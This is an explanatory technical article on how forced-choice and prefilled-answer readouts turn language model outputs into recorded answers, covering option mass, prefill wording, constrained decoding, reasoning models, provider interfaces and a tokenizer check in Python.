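# Validating forced-choice and prefilled-answer readout in language model evaluations

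## What a forced-choice or prefilled readout measures

Evaluators often test a language model by asking it to pick from a short list of answers, such as A and B, called the option set. In a forced-choice evaluation, they count only answers from the option set. In a prefilled evaluation, they also write the opening words of the model's reply, and the model continues from there. In both cases, the readout is the procedure that turns the model's output into a recorded answer.

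In *RAMP*, Zeng, Oiao and colleagues (2026) treated the readout as a component of the evaluation rather than an implementation detail. They kept the models, pictures and underlying questions fixed and changed how the answer was requested and scored, from the words "yes" and "no" to the letters A and B. On 500 questions about objects in pictures, accuracy fell by 20.2 percentage points for one small vision-language model and by 16.4 for another, and barely changed for a third.

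### Tokens, probabilities and the assistant's turn

A language model works on pieces of text called tokens. A token can be a word, part of a word, a punctuation mark or sometimes just a space. Given the tokens so far, the model computes a raw score (a logit) for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function turns these scores into probabilities that sum to one, which form the next-token distribution. To generate text, software picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the end of the text and runs the model again.

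The probability of a longer answer is a product, one factor per token, so evaluators usually take logarithms and add. Biderman, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons from the Trenches on Reproducible Evaluation of Language Models*, give the formula that their widely used library lm-eval applies to an answer $y$ of $m$ tokens after a prompt $x$:

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \sum_{i=0}^{m-1} \log p(y_i \mid x, y_0, \ldots, y_{i-1})$$

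Full-sequence scoring scores each option by this whole sum. If every option is a single token, the sum has one term, and a single pass through the model gives the scores of all the options.

Developers first train a model to predict the next token over a very large body of text. The result is a base model, which continues whatever string it receives. Further training on instructions and conversations turns it into a chat model, which continues a conversation made of messages with roles such as "user" and "assistant" (Hugging Face, *Getting Started with Chat Templates for Text LLMs*). The chat model still receives a single sequence of tokens. A chat template writes the messages out as that sequence, with markers to separate the turns. The rendered prompt is the exact text and tokens that the model receives. Software can have the template end with a marker that opens the assistant's turn, so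 that the next token is the first token of the reply (Hugging Face, *Chat templates*).

Take a small question:

> Which is heavier, a litre of water or a litre of olive oil?
> A. Water
> B. Olive oil
> Reply with only A or B.

The evaluator can put it to a chat model in two forms.

| Form | What follows the marker that opens the assistant's turn | Scored position |
|---|---|---|
| Plain forced choice | Nothing | The first token of the reply |
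| Prefilled | "The correct option is:" | The token after the colon |

The scored position is the place in the sequence where the readout takes its probabilities. The words in the second row are the prefill, taken from *Improving LLM First-Token Predictions in Multiple-Choice Question Answering via Output Prefilling* (Cappelletti, Poppi and colleagues, 2025). The model processes these words as if it had already written them, and a bare letter is a far more natural continuation after them than at the start of the reply. Standard tools support prefilling. Hugging Face's *Transformers documentation* describes a setting that makes the model continue a half-written reply instead of starting a new message, and the *chat templates* section of the lm-evaluation-harness manual shows how to add "The answer is: " after the assistant marker.

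### How 4% of the probability becomes a 75% answer

As an invented example, suppose that in the plain form the next token is "I" with probability 0.62, presumably because the model is about to write something like "I think". "A" has probability 0.03, "B" has 0.01, and thousands of other tokens share the remaining 0.34.

A forced-choice readout looks up the entries for A and B and ignores the rest. To get a figure that reads as a probability, it usually divides each by their total:

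$$\frac{0.03}{0.03 + 0.01} = 0.75$$

The results file then has "A, 75%" for this item. The denominator, 0.04, is the option mass, which is the total next-token probability on the distinct first tokens of the permitted answers. The 0.75 is the renormalised probability, and multiplying it by the option mass gives the 0.03 that the model assigned to "A".

The division discards the option mass, and we cannot recover it from the 75%. A model that put 0.72 on "A" and 0.24 on "B" would also get 75%, with 96% of its probability on the two letters. Comparing log probabilities or logits does not recover the option mass either, since the gap between the two options is log 3 in both cases.

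The renormalised figure correctly shows how the probability would divide if the next token had to be one of these two. *Recompute or Reuse?* (2026), a paper on how vision-language models revise their answers, describes its own two-way score as a relative preference between two fixed candidates, not a calibrated probability over all possible answers. *What Single-Prompt Accuracy Misses* (2026), a reliability audit of language models, notes that normalising over the answer letters removes the probability that went to whitespace, punctuation and the opening words of reasoning. Sometimes an evaluator wants to remove that probability. But "the model is 75% confident in A" is a different claim, and in the invented case the model was most likely about to write a sentence whose conclusion nobody has looked at.

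Real distributions can be far more lopsided. In *Scoring the Wrong Question*, Guo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave models a prompt that quoted a multiple-choice reading question, including its instruction to answer A, B, C or D. The prompt then asked how many out of 100 readers would get the question right, with 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 as the permitted answers. On one item, Qwen3-4B gave the letter "A" a probability of 1.0, to the precision shown. The first tokens of the five permitted numbers had a combined probability of $5.36 \times 10^{-12}$, of which $5.27 \times 10^{-12}$ was on "5", the start of 50. Renormalising over those first tokens gives a forecast of 50 with about 98% confidence. When the model wrote freely, it produced "A", followed by 50 on the next line. The readout had scored the forecast at a position where the model was still answering the quoted question. Leaving a reasoning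 model's thinking block open has a similar effect. In *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), a study of how models choose numbers, the permitted answers then held about $6 \times 10^{-15}$ of the probability.

A probability readout records an answer for every item, even when the model would not have given any of the permitted answers. It selects the more probable of the two options, however small both probabilities are, and the resulting confidences can look plausible, so the results file does not reveal the failure. By contrast, when a program searches a written reply for a letter and finds none, it records an unparsed item that someone can count.

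### Where the practice came from, and why it persists

The method suited the models it was designed for. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, included tasks in which the model chose between possible completions of a text. Biderman and colleagues credit it with the rule that evaluators still use, which is to compute the log-probability of each answer string after the prompt and take the highest. *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2020) applied a first-token version to MMLU, a test of 57 subjects from elementary mathematics to law. Its prompts ended with "Answer: " and the prediction was the most probable of A, B, C and D. The largest GPT-3 model scored 43.9% with up to five solved examples in the prompt, compared with 25% for guessing.

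GPT-3 was a base model, so it did not tend to open with "I think" or "Sure". Each solved example in the prompt showed a letter straight after "Answer:", which made a letter the obvious continuation. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2024) recount in *Look at the Text* that base models followed instructions so poorly that evaluators could not interpret their completions, and ranked the options by probability instead. Evaluators kept using this method with chat models, although Wang and colleagues argue that it is less justified there, because chat models can answer in words and their first token may not represent the answer they go on to give.

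Forced-choice scoring persists partly because free-form answers are hard to grade. A model can word one correct answer in countless ways, and Biderman and colleagues point out that the best automatic tools for judging whether two wordings mean the same thing are themselves language models, the kind of system being evaluated. A fixed list of answers avoids this problem. *The CompMath-MCQ Dataset* (2026), which introduces a set of university-level mathematics questions, adds that scoring the options needs no parser to extract a letter from conversational text and gives the same result on every run, whereas sampled text varies. NVIDIA's *Log-Probability Evaluation*, a guide for users of the company's evaluation software, recommends the method as faster, because the model generates no text, and as ideal for base models.

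A forced-choice or prefilled readout also yields probabilities, which give more detail than right-or-wrong marks. *How to Evaluate When You Don't Know How to Evaluate?* (Qian, Samuel and colleagues, 2026) compares ways of tracking models during early training. If the probability of the correct answer rises steadily, accuracy on that question stays at zero until the answer overtakes the other options, whereas a probability-based score shows the earlier increase. The paper distinguishes the correct answer's own probability from its probability conditional on the option set. In the water-and-oil example, these would be 0.03 and 0.75. The paper found the first score more useful for small models in early training.

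The method is limited because many commercial interfaces do not expose log-probabilities, as Biderman and colleagues complained in 2024. *MORABLES* (2025), a benchmark built on fables, could get the 20 most likely tokens from GPT-4o but nothing comparable from the Claude, Gemini and reasoning models it tested. When log-probabilities are unavailable, evaluators can still instruct the model to choose an option and record the letter it writes.

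### What people use it for

The oldest use of these readouts is in knowledge tests such as MMLU, but they are also used to survey models' opinions, preferences and values. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) showed 23 models pairs drawn from 500 descriptions of possible states of the world, asked which state each model would prefer, and ended the prompt with a request to respond with only "A" or "B". They repeated the questions with the order swapped, counted the replies, and fitted a numerical utility to every state. A bad readout is harder to notice in a survey than in an exam, because a survey has no answer key. On MMLU, a broken readout may push the score towards the chance level of 25%, which may prompt someone to investigate, whereas strange survey results could be mistaken for the model's real preferences.

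Self-reports have the same weakness when nobody checks them against anything. Evaluators usually ask a model whether its earlier answer is true and take the probability of the token "True" as its confidence. Guo and colleagues found that this estimator, called P(True), was enabled in 23 of the 30 configurations of lm-polygraph, a library for measuring model uncertainty.

Forced-choice readout is also used with judge models, which grade other models' output or human work. By Guo and colleagues' count, 12 of the 44 judge configurations in AlpacaEval, a tool for comparing chat models, read log-probabilities over a fixed list. *Implicit and Explicit Research Quality Score Probabilities from ChatGPT* (2025) does something similar by hand for ratings of academic research. It takes the five most likely tokens where ChatGPT writes its score, keeps the valid scores, and rescales their probabilities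 to sum to 1. Any score outside the top five gets zero. In its worked example, the valid scores have probabilities of 0.3, 0.1 and 0.1, and dividing by their sum of 0.5 gives 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2.

### What a valid readout requires

A forced-choice or prefilled score supports a claim about a model only if it meets four conditions. The conditions are separate, so a readout can meet the first three and fail the last.

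1. The permitted answers are live at the scored position: the model has a real chance of writing one of them there. Option mass measures this directly, though how much is enough needs a threshold. Low mass does not prove that a score is worthless. On three Qwen3 models Guo and colleagues found that "True" and "False" together typically held less than a ten-millionth of the probability on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions. The renormalised balance between the two still ranked the models' correct answers above their wrong ones 86% of the time, where chance gives 50%. The reader forecasts, renormalised in the same way, ranked at chance. Without outside evidence an evaluator cannot tell which of these cases a low-mass score belongs to.

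2. The tokens scored are those the model would write. To a tokenizer, "yes", "Yes" and "yes" with a space in front can be three different tokens. On one item in Zeng and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B came out as answering "no" when the readout compared only the lowercase forms, with 44% on "yes". Adding the other spellings moved it to 54% and a "yes". The model's generated text was "Yes", which was also correct.

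3. The token expresses the intended answer to the intended question. Cappelletti and colleagues give the example of a reply that begins "A possible answer could be C", where a readout records A. The water-and-oil question has the same trap, since "A" might open "A litre of olive oil floats on water". Here option mass can be high and still mislead. The letter that Qwen3-4B produced in the forecasting test was a real answer too, to the question quoted inside the prompt.

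4. The result matches the behaviour that the evaluation makes claims about. If the claim concerns what a chat model tells its users, a forced letter has to agree with what the model writes when nobody forces it, and Wang and colleagues found that the two often part ways. If the claim concerns forecasts, they have to track outcomes. Guo and colleagues repaired their forecasting prompt with the prefill "Out of 100 such readers, about ", which put most of the probability on the permitted numbers. The forecasts of the three Qwen3 models then ranked readers' successes above their failures about 62% of the time, up from 49%. Measured by squared error, they were still slightly worse than answering 50 out of 100 every time.

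## Choosing the readout and writing the prefill

An evaluator can turn the water-and-oil question into a recorded answer in five main ways.

| Readout | What the evaluator does | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token at the start of the reply | Compares A and B at the first token after the assistant marker | One pass per question; adds no words to the reply | A chat model may be about to write a sentence |
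| First token after a prefill | Supplies the opening words, then compares A and B | One pass per question; usually puts far more probability on the options | The supplied words can change the answer |
| Full-sequence scoring | Adds the log-probabilities of all the tokens in each option | Handles options of several words | Usually one pass per option; long options lose probability with every token |
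| Constrained decoding | Lets the model generate, but blocks every token that cannot lead to a permitted answer | Every finished reply is a permitted answer | An improbable answer looks the same as a probable one |
| Generating and parsing | Lets the model write, then has a program or a judge model find the answer | Closest to what users see; failures are visible | Slower; parsing errors; no probabilities |

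*Inferring from Logits* (Ma, Ding and colleagues, 2025) compares ways of scoring options without generating text, on tasks that include clinical decisions with more than 10,000 options. It separates three choices: which position supplies the logits, which tokens stand for each option, and which formula turns those logits into a score. A prefill changes only the position, while full-sequence scoring changes which tokens stand for each option.

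The start of a chat model's reply is often a poor place to look for an answer, because training has made the opening words so predictable. *Diversifying RLVR Rollouts via First-Token Exploration* (2026) reports that when Gemma4-31B-it, a chat model from Google, was given school maths problems, its most likely opening token had a probability of 0.995 and its twentieth most likely about 0.0000003. Those problems had no lettered options, so the predictable opening didn't interfere with reading the answer. But if a model were equally predictable on a multiple-choice test, and its most likely opening token were "The", then A, B, C and D would share at most 0.5% of the probability.

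### Scoring whole options

Full-sequence scoring needs care at the end of an option. Suppose the options are the numbers from 1 to 30. A model that is about to write 17 may produce the "1" first, so the probability of "1" includes replies that continue to 17. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* deals with this by including the probability that the model stops after the number:

$$P(n) = \sum_{v \in \mathcal{T}(n)} \Big[\prod_i p(v_i \mid x, v_{<i})\Big] \times p(\text{stop} \mid x, v)$$

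Here $x$ is the prompt and $\mathcal{T}(n)$ contains the spellings of $n$ that the evaluator scores, here with and without a leading space. The sum of $P(n)$ over all the permitted numbers is the probability that the model writes a valid answer and nothing else. This is stricter than option mass, which counts only first tokens. Scoring the numbers up to 100 takes little compute, at most 200 short passes, but scoring 10,000 clinical codes the same way would take a lot.

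When options differ in length, each extra token multiplies the score by a number below one, so "Water" has an advantage over "Olive oil" regardless of which is correct. To compensate, evaluators often divide the log-probability by the number of tokens or characters, but the choice of divisor can change which option wins. Using letters as the options avoids the problem, so it makes sense to keep full-sequence scoring for cases where the options have to be words.

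### How constrained decoding forces an answer

In constrained decoding, software blocks every token that can't lead to a permitted answer and renormalises the probabilities of the rest before choosing the next token. In the water-and-oil example, it writes "A" three times out of four if it samples, and every time if it takes the most probable token. The evaluator then sees only "A" in the output and can't tell that the option mass was low.

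Options of several tokens make this worse, because the software rescales at every step without looking ahead. In an invented example, a survey offers the options "Agree", "Disagree" and "Neither agree nor disagree". The model is about to write something like "Neither side has made its case", so "Neither" has a probability of 0.05, compared with 0.04 for "Agree" and 0.03 for "Disagree". The software picks "Neither" and must then write "agree nor disagree", the only continuation allowed, even if the model gave "agree" a probability of 0.02 at that point. The full neutral answer had a probability of at most $0.05 \times 0.02 = 0.001$. Full-sequence scoring would have chosen "Agree", which was about forty times more probable.

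Constrained decoding guarantees the format of an answer, but an evaluator has to check separately whether the model would have given that answer without the constraint. Adding a permitted value such as "none of these" partly addresses this by giving the model another way to answer.

### When to use which

Generating and parsing is the natural choice when the claim is about the answers a model gives its users. But it yields only one answer per reply, which can be too coarse. When Guo and colleagues took the reader forecasts from the models' written output, Qwen3-14B wrote 70 for 232 of the 240 passages. Averaged over four models, the written forecasts ranked readers' successes above their failures about 8 percentage points less often than the probabilities after a prefill did.

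For a graded score over short labels, the first token after a prefill is usually the best starting point, if the model's weights or interface allow it. The first token without a prefill still suits base models with solved examples in the prompt. With chat models, it is more useful as a diagnostic because it shows how the reply would have begun.

### What prefilling did in eight open models

Cappelletti and colleagues provide the main evidence for prefilling. They tested eight open chat models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on fourteen multiple-choice benchmarks covering general knowledge, reading, school science, mathematics, logic, common sense and moral choices. They ran each model on each benchmark under three conditions. In the plain condition, they compared the option letters at the first token of the reply. In the instruction condition, they added "Please answer only with" and the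 list of options to the question. In the prefilled condition, they put "Given the question and the possible options, my answer is: " after the assistant marker.

They also checked which token was most probable in the whole vocabulary, not just among the letters. The valid-first-token rate is the share of items on which that token is a permitted answer. It is coarser than option mass because each item either passes or fails. An item with "The" at 0.40, "A" at 0.35 and "B" at 0.25 fails, although the letters together have 60% of the probability.

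The results on MMLU were as follows, all in percent. Accuracy is the usual kind, which compares only the option letters.

| Model | Valid first token, plain | Valid first token, prefilled | Accuracy, plain | Accuracy, instruction | Accuracy, prefilled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 9.5 | 99.3 | 63.1 | 63.7 | 68.4 |
| Qwen-2-7B | 85.9 | 97.0 | 68.9 | 68.3 | 69.1 |
| Gemma-7B | 0.0 | 56.4 | 45.9 | 48.1 | 52.4 |
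| Gemma-2-9B | 0.0 | 99.2 | 33.9 | 70.2 | 72.1 |
| Zephyr-7B | 65.8 | 89.9 | 57.5 | 55.9 | 58.8 |
| Ministral-8B | 37.1 | 55.3 | 62.1 | 57.0 | 63.9 |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | 27.6 | 61.9 | 65.1 | 58.1 | 66.0 |
| Phi-4-14B | 10.7 | 41.2 | 76.4 | 78.8 | 79.7 |

The two zeros occurred because both Gemma models began every reply with "The", so a letter was never the most probable token. The prefill fixed almost every item for Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. It fixed fewer than half for Phi-4, and on 59% of the questions the most probable token after the prefill was still not a letter.

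Over all fourteen benchmarks, prefilling raised accuracy by an average of 1.8 percentage points for Ministral-8B and up to 25.9 for Gemma-2-9B. The added instruction was much less reliable. On MMLU, it gave Gemma-2-9B most of its improvement but lowered the scores of four other models. Cappelletti and colleagues did not report results for the two combined, which I expect most evaluators would try first.

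Accuracy is a poor guide to whether the readout is working. On SciQ, a set of science questions, the plain readout gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 97.1%, although a letter was the most probable token on only 2.4% of the items. The same procedure gave Gemma-2-9B an accuracy of 31.8% and a valid-first-token rate of zero. A prefill raised its accuracy to 98.3%. Llama scored well without a prefill because the correct letter was usually more probable than the other letters, even when some other token was more probable than all of them.

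Cappelletti and colleagues slightly overstate the gains by describing them as consistent across all models and datasets. Accuracy fell in seven of the 112 combinations of model and benchmark. Six of these drops were 2.2 points or less. The seventh was Gemma-7B on Moral Stories, a test of moral choices, where accuracy fell from 77.5% to 64.3%. The added instruction lowered it almost as much, to 65.7%, so the cause is probably not specific to prefilling. Prefilling can also lower the valid-first-token rate. On Social IQa, which asks about social situations, Ministral-8B's rate fell from 94.3% to 71.5%, although its accuracy among the letters rose by about a point.

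A valid first token may still be the article in "A possible answer could be C". To detect this, Cappelletti and colleagues looked at what came next. They counted the number $S$ of different second tokens that followed a valid first token, and defined continuation diversity as

$$\text{CD} = \frac{S}{\text{valid-first-token rate}}$$

A model that always writes "A." or "B." has few different second tokens, while one that starts sentences with "A" has many. On MMLU, prefilling lowered the measure for Llama-3.1-8B from 4.38 to 0.05. The reported numbers are consistent with a rate expressed in percent, which puts $S$ at about 42 before the prefill and about 5 after it. The measure is flawed because its denominator is the valid-first-token rate, so it falls whenever that rate rises, even if the continuations stay the same. On a logarithmic scale, more than half of Llama's improvement comes from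 the change in that rate. It is better to report $S$ and the rate separately, and better still to read some of the continuations.

### Tests on newer models

All eight of these models date from 2024 or earlier. Guo and colleagues tested nine open models, including four sizes of Qwen3, on their reader-forecasting prompt. A prefill raised the median option mass from below one half to above it in every case. For Qwen3-32B, it rose from 0.004 to 0.999. Falcon-7b-instruct, one of the oldest models, reached only 0.53, and fell to 0.45 when the quoted questions came from another benchmark.

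In the number-choice experiments in *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*, Mistral-7B-Instruct assigned less than 0.0001 of its probability to valid numbers after the prefill "Answer: " in every range tested. So a prefill that works on one model may fail on another.

Lei, Lin and colleagues (2026) report results in *Thinking Inertia* that appear to directly contradict those of Cappelletti and colleagues. They turned off the reasoning mode of three Qwen3 models and DeepSeek-V4-Flash, then compared ordinary replies with replies prefilled with "The answer is" and the opening of an answer box. The prefill reduced mean accuracy on multiple-choice questions from 77.7% to 59.9%. It reduced accuracy by 9 points on yes-or-no questions and by 51 points on open-ended mathematics.

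The baselines explain much of the difference. Cappelletti and colleagues compared two first-token readouts, neither of which let the model reason before answering. Lei and colleagues compared a prefill with replies in which the model could write before answering. Across their models, nearly half of the multiple-choice replies contained some explicit reasoning even with the reasoning mode off, and the prefill left no room for it before the answer. An instruction to answer directly without reasoning lowered scores by only about 5 points, so the prefill lowered them further in other ways. Some of this further drop came from the answer format, because the scoring took the first answer box, which was sometimes empty or unclosed, and ignored later corrections.

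Together, these results suggest that a prefill improves a first-token readout but does not replace working through a problem in writing. Cappelletti and colleagues found a milder form of this limitation when they compared prefilled scores with free answers classified by other models. The prefilled scores were about as accurate as the free answers on most benchmarks, but less accurate on MathQA and the harder of two sets of science questions, both of which need several steps.

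Prefilling also seems to help mainly by getting the model to produce a label. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) tried almost the same wording as Cappelletti and colleagues on open-ended questions. Accuracy did not meaningfully improve, changing by +0.8, +0.7 and −0.7 points in three tests.

### Writing the prefill

The assistant's turn has to stay open after the prefill. If the software adds an end-of-turn marker after the supplied words, the reply is marked as finished, and the model starts new text instead of continuing it. If the words are put in the user's message instead, they become part of the question, and the model may or may not repeat them.

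The prefill should indicate the kind of answer wanted without favouring any option. *On the Tip of the Tongue* reports an extreme case, in which the prefill was the first token of an answer. Accuracy rose by 9 to 23 points when that answer was correct and fell by 7 to 15 points when it was plausible but wrong. Grammar can also favour an option by accident. "The better choice is an" favours an apple over a pear. "I" fits "agree" and "disagree" but not "neutral", so it would lower the neutral score in a survey whatever the model's view. "Yes, I would choose" is a bad prefill for any question on which the model might refuse or object.

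Even a prefill without content can affect results when the model goes on to generate more text. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) fixed the first two tokens of a base model's reply, a full stop with two line breaks and then "Okay". With this prefill, Olmo-3-7B solved 1.4 to 1.9 times as many problems on five mathematics and programming benchmarks. The effect on a single-letter answer is likely to be smaller, because the model writes no solution after the cue, but these tests did not measure it.

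The prefill should stop where the label begins and match the question's label format. Anthropic's guide *Using the Messages API* gives an example question with options marked (A), (B) and (C), and the prefill "The answer is (". After the open bracket, a letter is almost the only sensible continuation. Ending the prefill with a space is riskier because it can change which tokens the model is likely to produce next.

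Length seems to matter less. Guo and colleagues replaced "Out of 100 such readers, about " with "Number: " and the forecasts ranked almost equally well, at 61.6% and 61.5%. Cappelletti and colleagues tried ten wordings, from "I choose: " to a long sentence about context and underlying assumptions. On MMLU, the standard deviation across the wordings was below one percentage point for every model. On Moral Stories, it ranged from 2.8 to 9.0 points, and Gemma-7B averaged 70.4%, six points above its score with the default wording. Wording mattered most on the moral questions, so surveys of values and preferences may also be sensitive to it.

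Some of the figures on wording cannot be right. Phi-4's accuracy on RACE, a reading test, is 73.4% with the default wording, but its average over the ten wordings is 87.2%, with a standard deviation of 0.3 points. The default is one of the ten, and a single value that far from the mean would make the standard deviation more than 4 points. Zephyr-7B's figures are nearly the reverse, at 87.3% with the default wording and 73.4% on average, and the two models show the same pattern on two other benchmarks. Most likely, someone swapped the two models' rows in one set of results. Correcting the swap would also remove a 5.8-point gain for Phi-4 on a logic test, which the paper gives as an example of sensitivity to wording.

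Three to five wordings, fixed before the main run, are enough to reveal a large effect. An evaluator can use the valid-first-token rate to discard wordings that fail to produce a label. Choosing the wording with the highest accuracy is a mistake because it tunes the test to the model. The equivalent mistake in a survey is choosing the wording that gives the expected opinion. It is better to report the average and spread of results across the remaining wordings.

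### Reasoning models

A reasoning model writes its working in a separate block before it replies, with one marker to open the block and another to close it. With the default template, Qwen3-0.6B generates the opening marker as its first token with probability 0.99965, according to *3, 7, 14, 17, 42*. An evaluator therefore has to close the block or let the model complete it before reading an answer.

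The evaluator can close the thinking block by having the template insert an empty one, usually through a setting that turns thinking off, and putting the prefill after the closing marker. One pass is then enough, as with an ordinary chat model, but the readout measures the answer the model gives without its usual thinking. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* used this setting for all its Qwen3 results and warns that they may not hold for the default thinking mode. If users have thinking on, a score measured this way does not describe the answers they will see.

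Closing the block does not stop the model from reasoning in the visible reply either. With thinking off, Lei and colleagues counted how often models output only the answer. On MMLU's humanities questions, Qwen3-32B did so 95.5% of the time and DeepSeek-V4-Flash 1.7%. On science and mathematics questions, the rates were 36.4% and 0.3%. A readout at the start of DeepSeek-V4-Flash's reply would therefore usually measure the model at the beginning of an explanation, even if the evaluator had closed the block correctly.

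The alternative is to let the model write its reasoning up to the closing marker, add the prefill and read the next token. This is closer to normal use, but the probabilities now depend on the particular reasoning that the model happened to write. If it ended with "so the answer is B", B will have a probability near one, however doubtful the model was at the start. The probability of answer $a$ to prompt $x$ is an average over all the reasoning $r$ that the model might have produced, which the evaluator can estimate from $K$ samples:

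$$P(a \mid x) = \sum_r P(r \mid x)\, P(a \mid x, r) \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P(a \mid x, r_k)$$

Suppose seven out of ten samples end by favouring A and three by favouring B, each with a probability of about 0.99. The estimate for A is then about 0.70, whereas a single sample would have put it at about 0.99 or 0.01. Some samples will also reach the length limit before the block closes. The evaluator should count these separately, because forcing the block closed mixes the two methods.

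### What provider interfaces allow

Anyone who runs an open model on their own hardware can use all of these readouts. With a commercial model, the provider decides which ones are available, and the rules differ between models from the same company.

Anthropic's guide still demonstrates a prefilled multiple-choice question with a limit of one generated token, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, although most of its other examples use the newer Claude Opus 5.5. Some models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, do not support prefilling, and according to Anthropic's reference for the same interface, they return an error if a request includes a prefill. An older guide, Anthropic's *Prefill Claude's response*, also rules out combining a prefill with extended thinking, the company's term for its reasoning mode. The example responses contain text and token counts but no probabilities, so even where prefilling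 works, the evaluator gets a letter with no indication of how close the decision was.

For OpenAI's models, the main question is whether log-probabilities are available. Microsoft, which offers these models through Azure, listed log-probabilities as unsupported with reasoning models in August 2025. Later reports on OpenAI's developer forum vary by model and settings. In the thread *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a user who had set the reasoning effort to "none" could get the 20 most probable tokens from GPT-5.4 but not from GPT-5.4-mini. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, another user found that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 returned an empty list of log-probabilities when the request enforced a fixed output format. A commenter in *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* believes, without offering proof, that the probabilities OpenAI does return leave out special tokens, which would make option mass look too high.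 These are users' observations, and OpenAI can change the behaviour at any time, so an evaluator should send a test request to the exact model and settings before designing a study around them.

In *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, Jiri_Podivin reported a similar problem with Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, which returned an error when asked for log-probabilities through an interface that imitates OpenAI's. A reply on Google's developer forum confirmed that this interface did not yet support them, but left open what Gemini's native interface returns. Lei and colleagues left GPT-5.4 and Gemini-3-Flash out of their prefilled runs because they could not verify an interface that would continue a half-written reply.

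Enforced formats are easier to find. Google Cloud's *Structured outputs with Anthropic Claude models* describes how a caller can make Claude's output conform to a JSON schema, a formal description of the fields and values in a reply. A schema with one field that accepts only "A", "B" or "none of these" amounts to an enforced option list. It has the weakness of all constrained decoding, and without log-probabilities the evaluator cannot see how much the constraint changed the answer.

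If an interface offers neither a prefill nor log-probabilities, the evaluator can ask for a bare letter, sample the same question many times and count the answers. The share of replies with a valid answer then replaces the valid-first-token rate, and the split among the valid replies replaces the renormalised probability. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* checked this method against computed probabilities on Qwen3-0.6B. In 5,000 sampled replies, 14.4% were valid numbers, compared with a computed 15.0%, and the most common number made up 58.7% of the valid replies, compared with a computed 57.9%.

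Most evaluators cannot collect 5,000 samples per question. With $n$ valid replies and a true share $p$, the standard error is $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$, or about 4 percentage points for a share of 75% and 100 replies. So 100 replies are enough to distinguish 75% from an even split, but not from 80%.

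## Checking the rendered prompt and the answer tokens

Evaluators write prefills and options as text, but the model receives token IDs, and the readout looks up the probabilities of a few IDs at one position. If it looks up the wrong IDs, or if the prompt ends somewhere the evaluator didn't intend, the results can still look plausible, as *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* warns. The check below needs only the tokenizer and the chat template, so it finds many such errors before the model runs.

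### The check, step by step

1. Render the prompt with the chat template, add any prefill, and print the result with its spaces and line breaks visible.
2. Inspect the last characters and the token numbers at both ends. The prompt should end with the last token of the prefill or, without a prefill, with the opening of the assistant's turn.
3. Join each option to the prompt and tokenise the two as one string. An option can have different tokens when it stands alone.
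4. Confirm that the result begins with exactly the prompt's own tokens. If it does, the tokens that remain belong to the option.
5. For a first-token readout, confirm that the first of those remaining tokens is different for every option.

With Hugging Face's Transformers library, this takes a few lines:

```python
text = tokenizer.apply_chat_template(
    messages, tokenize=False, add_generation_prompt=True) + prefill
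prompt = tokenizer(text, add_special_tokens=False)["input_ids"]
print(repr(text[-60:]), prompt[:3], prompt[-3:], len(prompt))

first = {}
for option in options:
    full = tokenizer(text + option, add_special_tokens=False)["input_ids"]
    if full[:len(prompt)] != prompt:
        raise ValueError(f"{option!r} changes the prompt's tokens")
    first[option] = full[len(prompt)]
if len(set(first.values())) < len(options):
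    raise ValueError("two options share a first token")
```

The model should then receive the list `prompt` itself, because tokenising the text again elsewhere could bring back an error that the check had ruled out.

Guo and colleagues print one of their reader-forecasting prompts in full. For Qwen3-4B, the rendered prompt has 704 characters and 178 tokens, and it ends with the line break after the word "assistant" (token ID 198). After this prompt, each of the permitted answers 10, 30, 50, 70 and 90 takes two tokens, and their first tokens have IDs 16, 18, 20, 22 and 24. The prompt passes every step of the check, but Qwen3-4B still gave the letter "A" a probability of 1.0 after it, so passing shows only that the readout looks up the intended tokens.

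Guo and colleagues confirmed that the printed prompt was the one their run had scored by matching its last 60 characters, its token count and its last token number. Saving these three with the results adds almost no overhead and lets others check later whether a new version of the template has changed the prompt. If any option fails step 4, their code records no option mass for that item, rather than a zero, which could be mistaken for a measurement.

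Evaluators have to repeat the check whenever the model, prompt, prefill or options change. Guo and colleagues combined three forms of their prompt with three endings of the quoted question and tokenised the options after each of the nine combinations. For six of seven models, the options had different first tokens in all nine. For Phi-3, the options had different first tokens only in the three combinations with a prefill.

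### Faults in the template

In the token sequences below, a vertical bar separates tokens and a raised dot stands for a space.

Many models expect one special token at the very start of the text. Some chat templates write this token into the rendered prompt, and many tokenizers also add it themselves. An evaluator who renders the prompt first and tokenises it afterwards can end up with two:

`start | start | user's turn | Which | ·is | ·heavier`

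The same number then appears twice at the beginning of the token list. Models rarely see a doubled start token in training, so it is hard to predict how much it will shift the probabilities. The code above prevents the duplicate by telling the tokenizer to add nothing. But if the template doesn't write a start token either, the prompt will have none, so the first few numbers need checking either way. Typing the template's markers by hand is also risky. If one character is wrong, the tokenizer splits the marker into ordinary pieces of text, and the model doesn't receive a marker.

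An end-of-turn marker after the prefill moves the scored position out of the reply. The first sequence here is correct and the second is not:

`assistant's turn | The | ·answer | ·is | :`

`assistant's turn | The | ·answer | ·is | : | end of turn | line break`

After the second prompt, the next token would probably open a new turn, but the readout still compares the probabilities of A and B there. The two prompts look almost identical in software that hides special tokens when it prints text, so step 2 includes the token numbers. Some software also opens a second assistant turn after closing the first.

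The lm-evaluation-harness avoids both problems. According to Guo and colleagues, it puts the prefill in an assistant message, suppresses the second opening and has the model continue the unfinished message. Their code instead adds the prefill to the end of the rendered text, as in the example above. They did not test whether the two methods produce identical prompts, so anyone who moves an evaluation from one tool to another should print both prompts.

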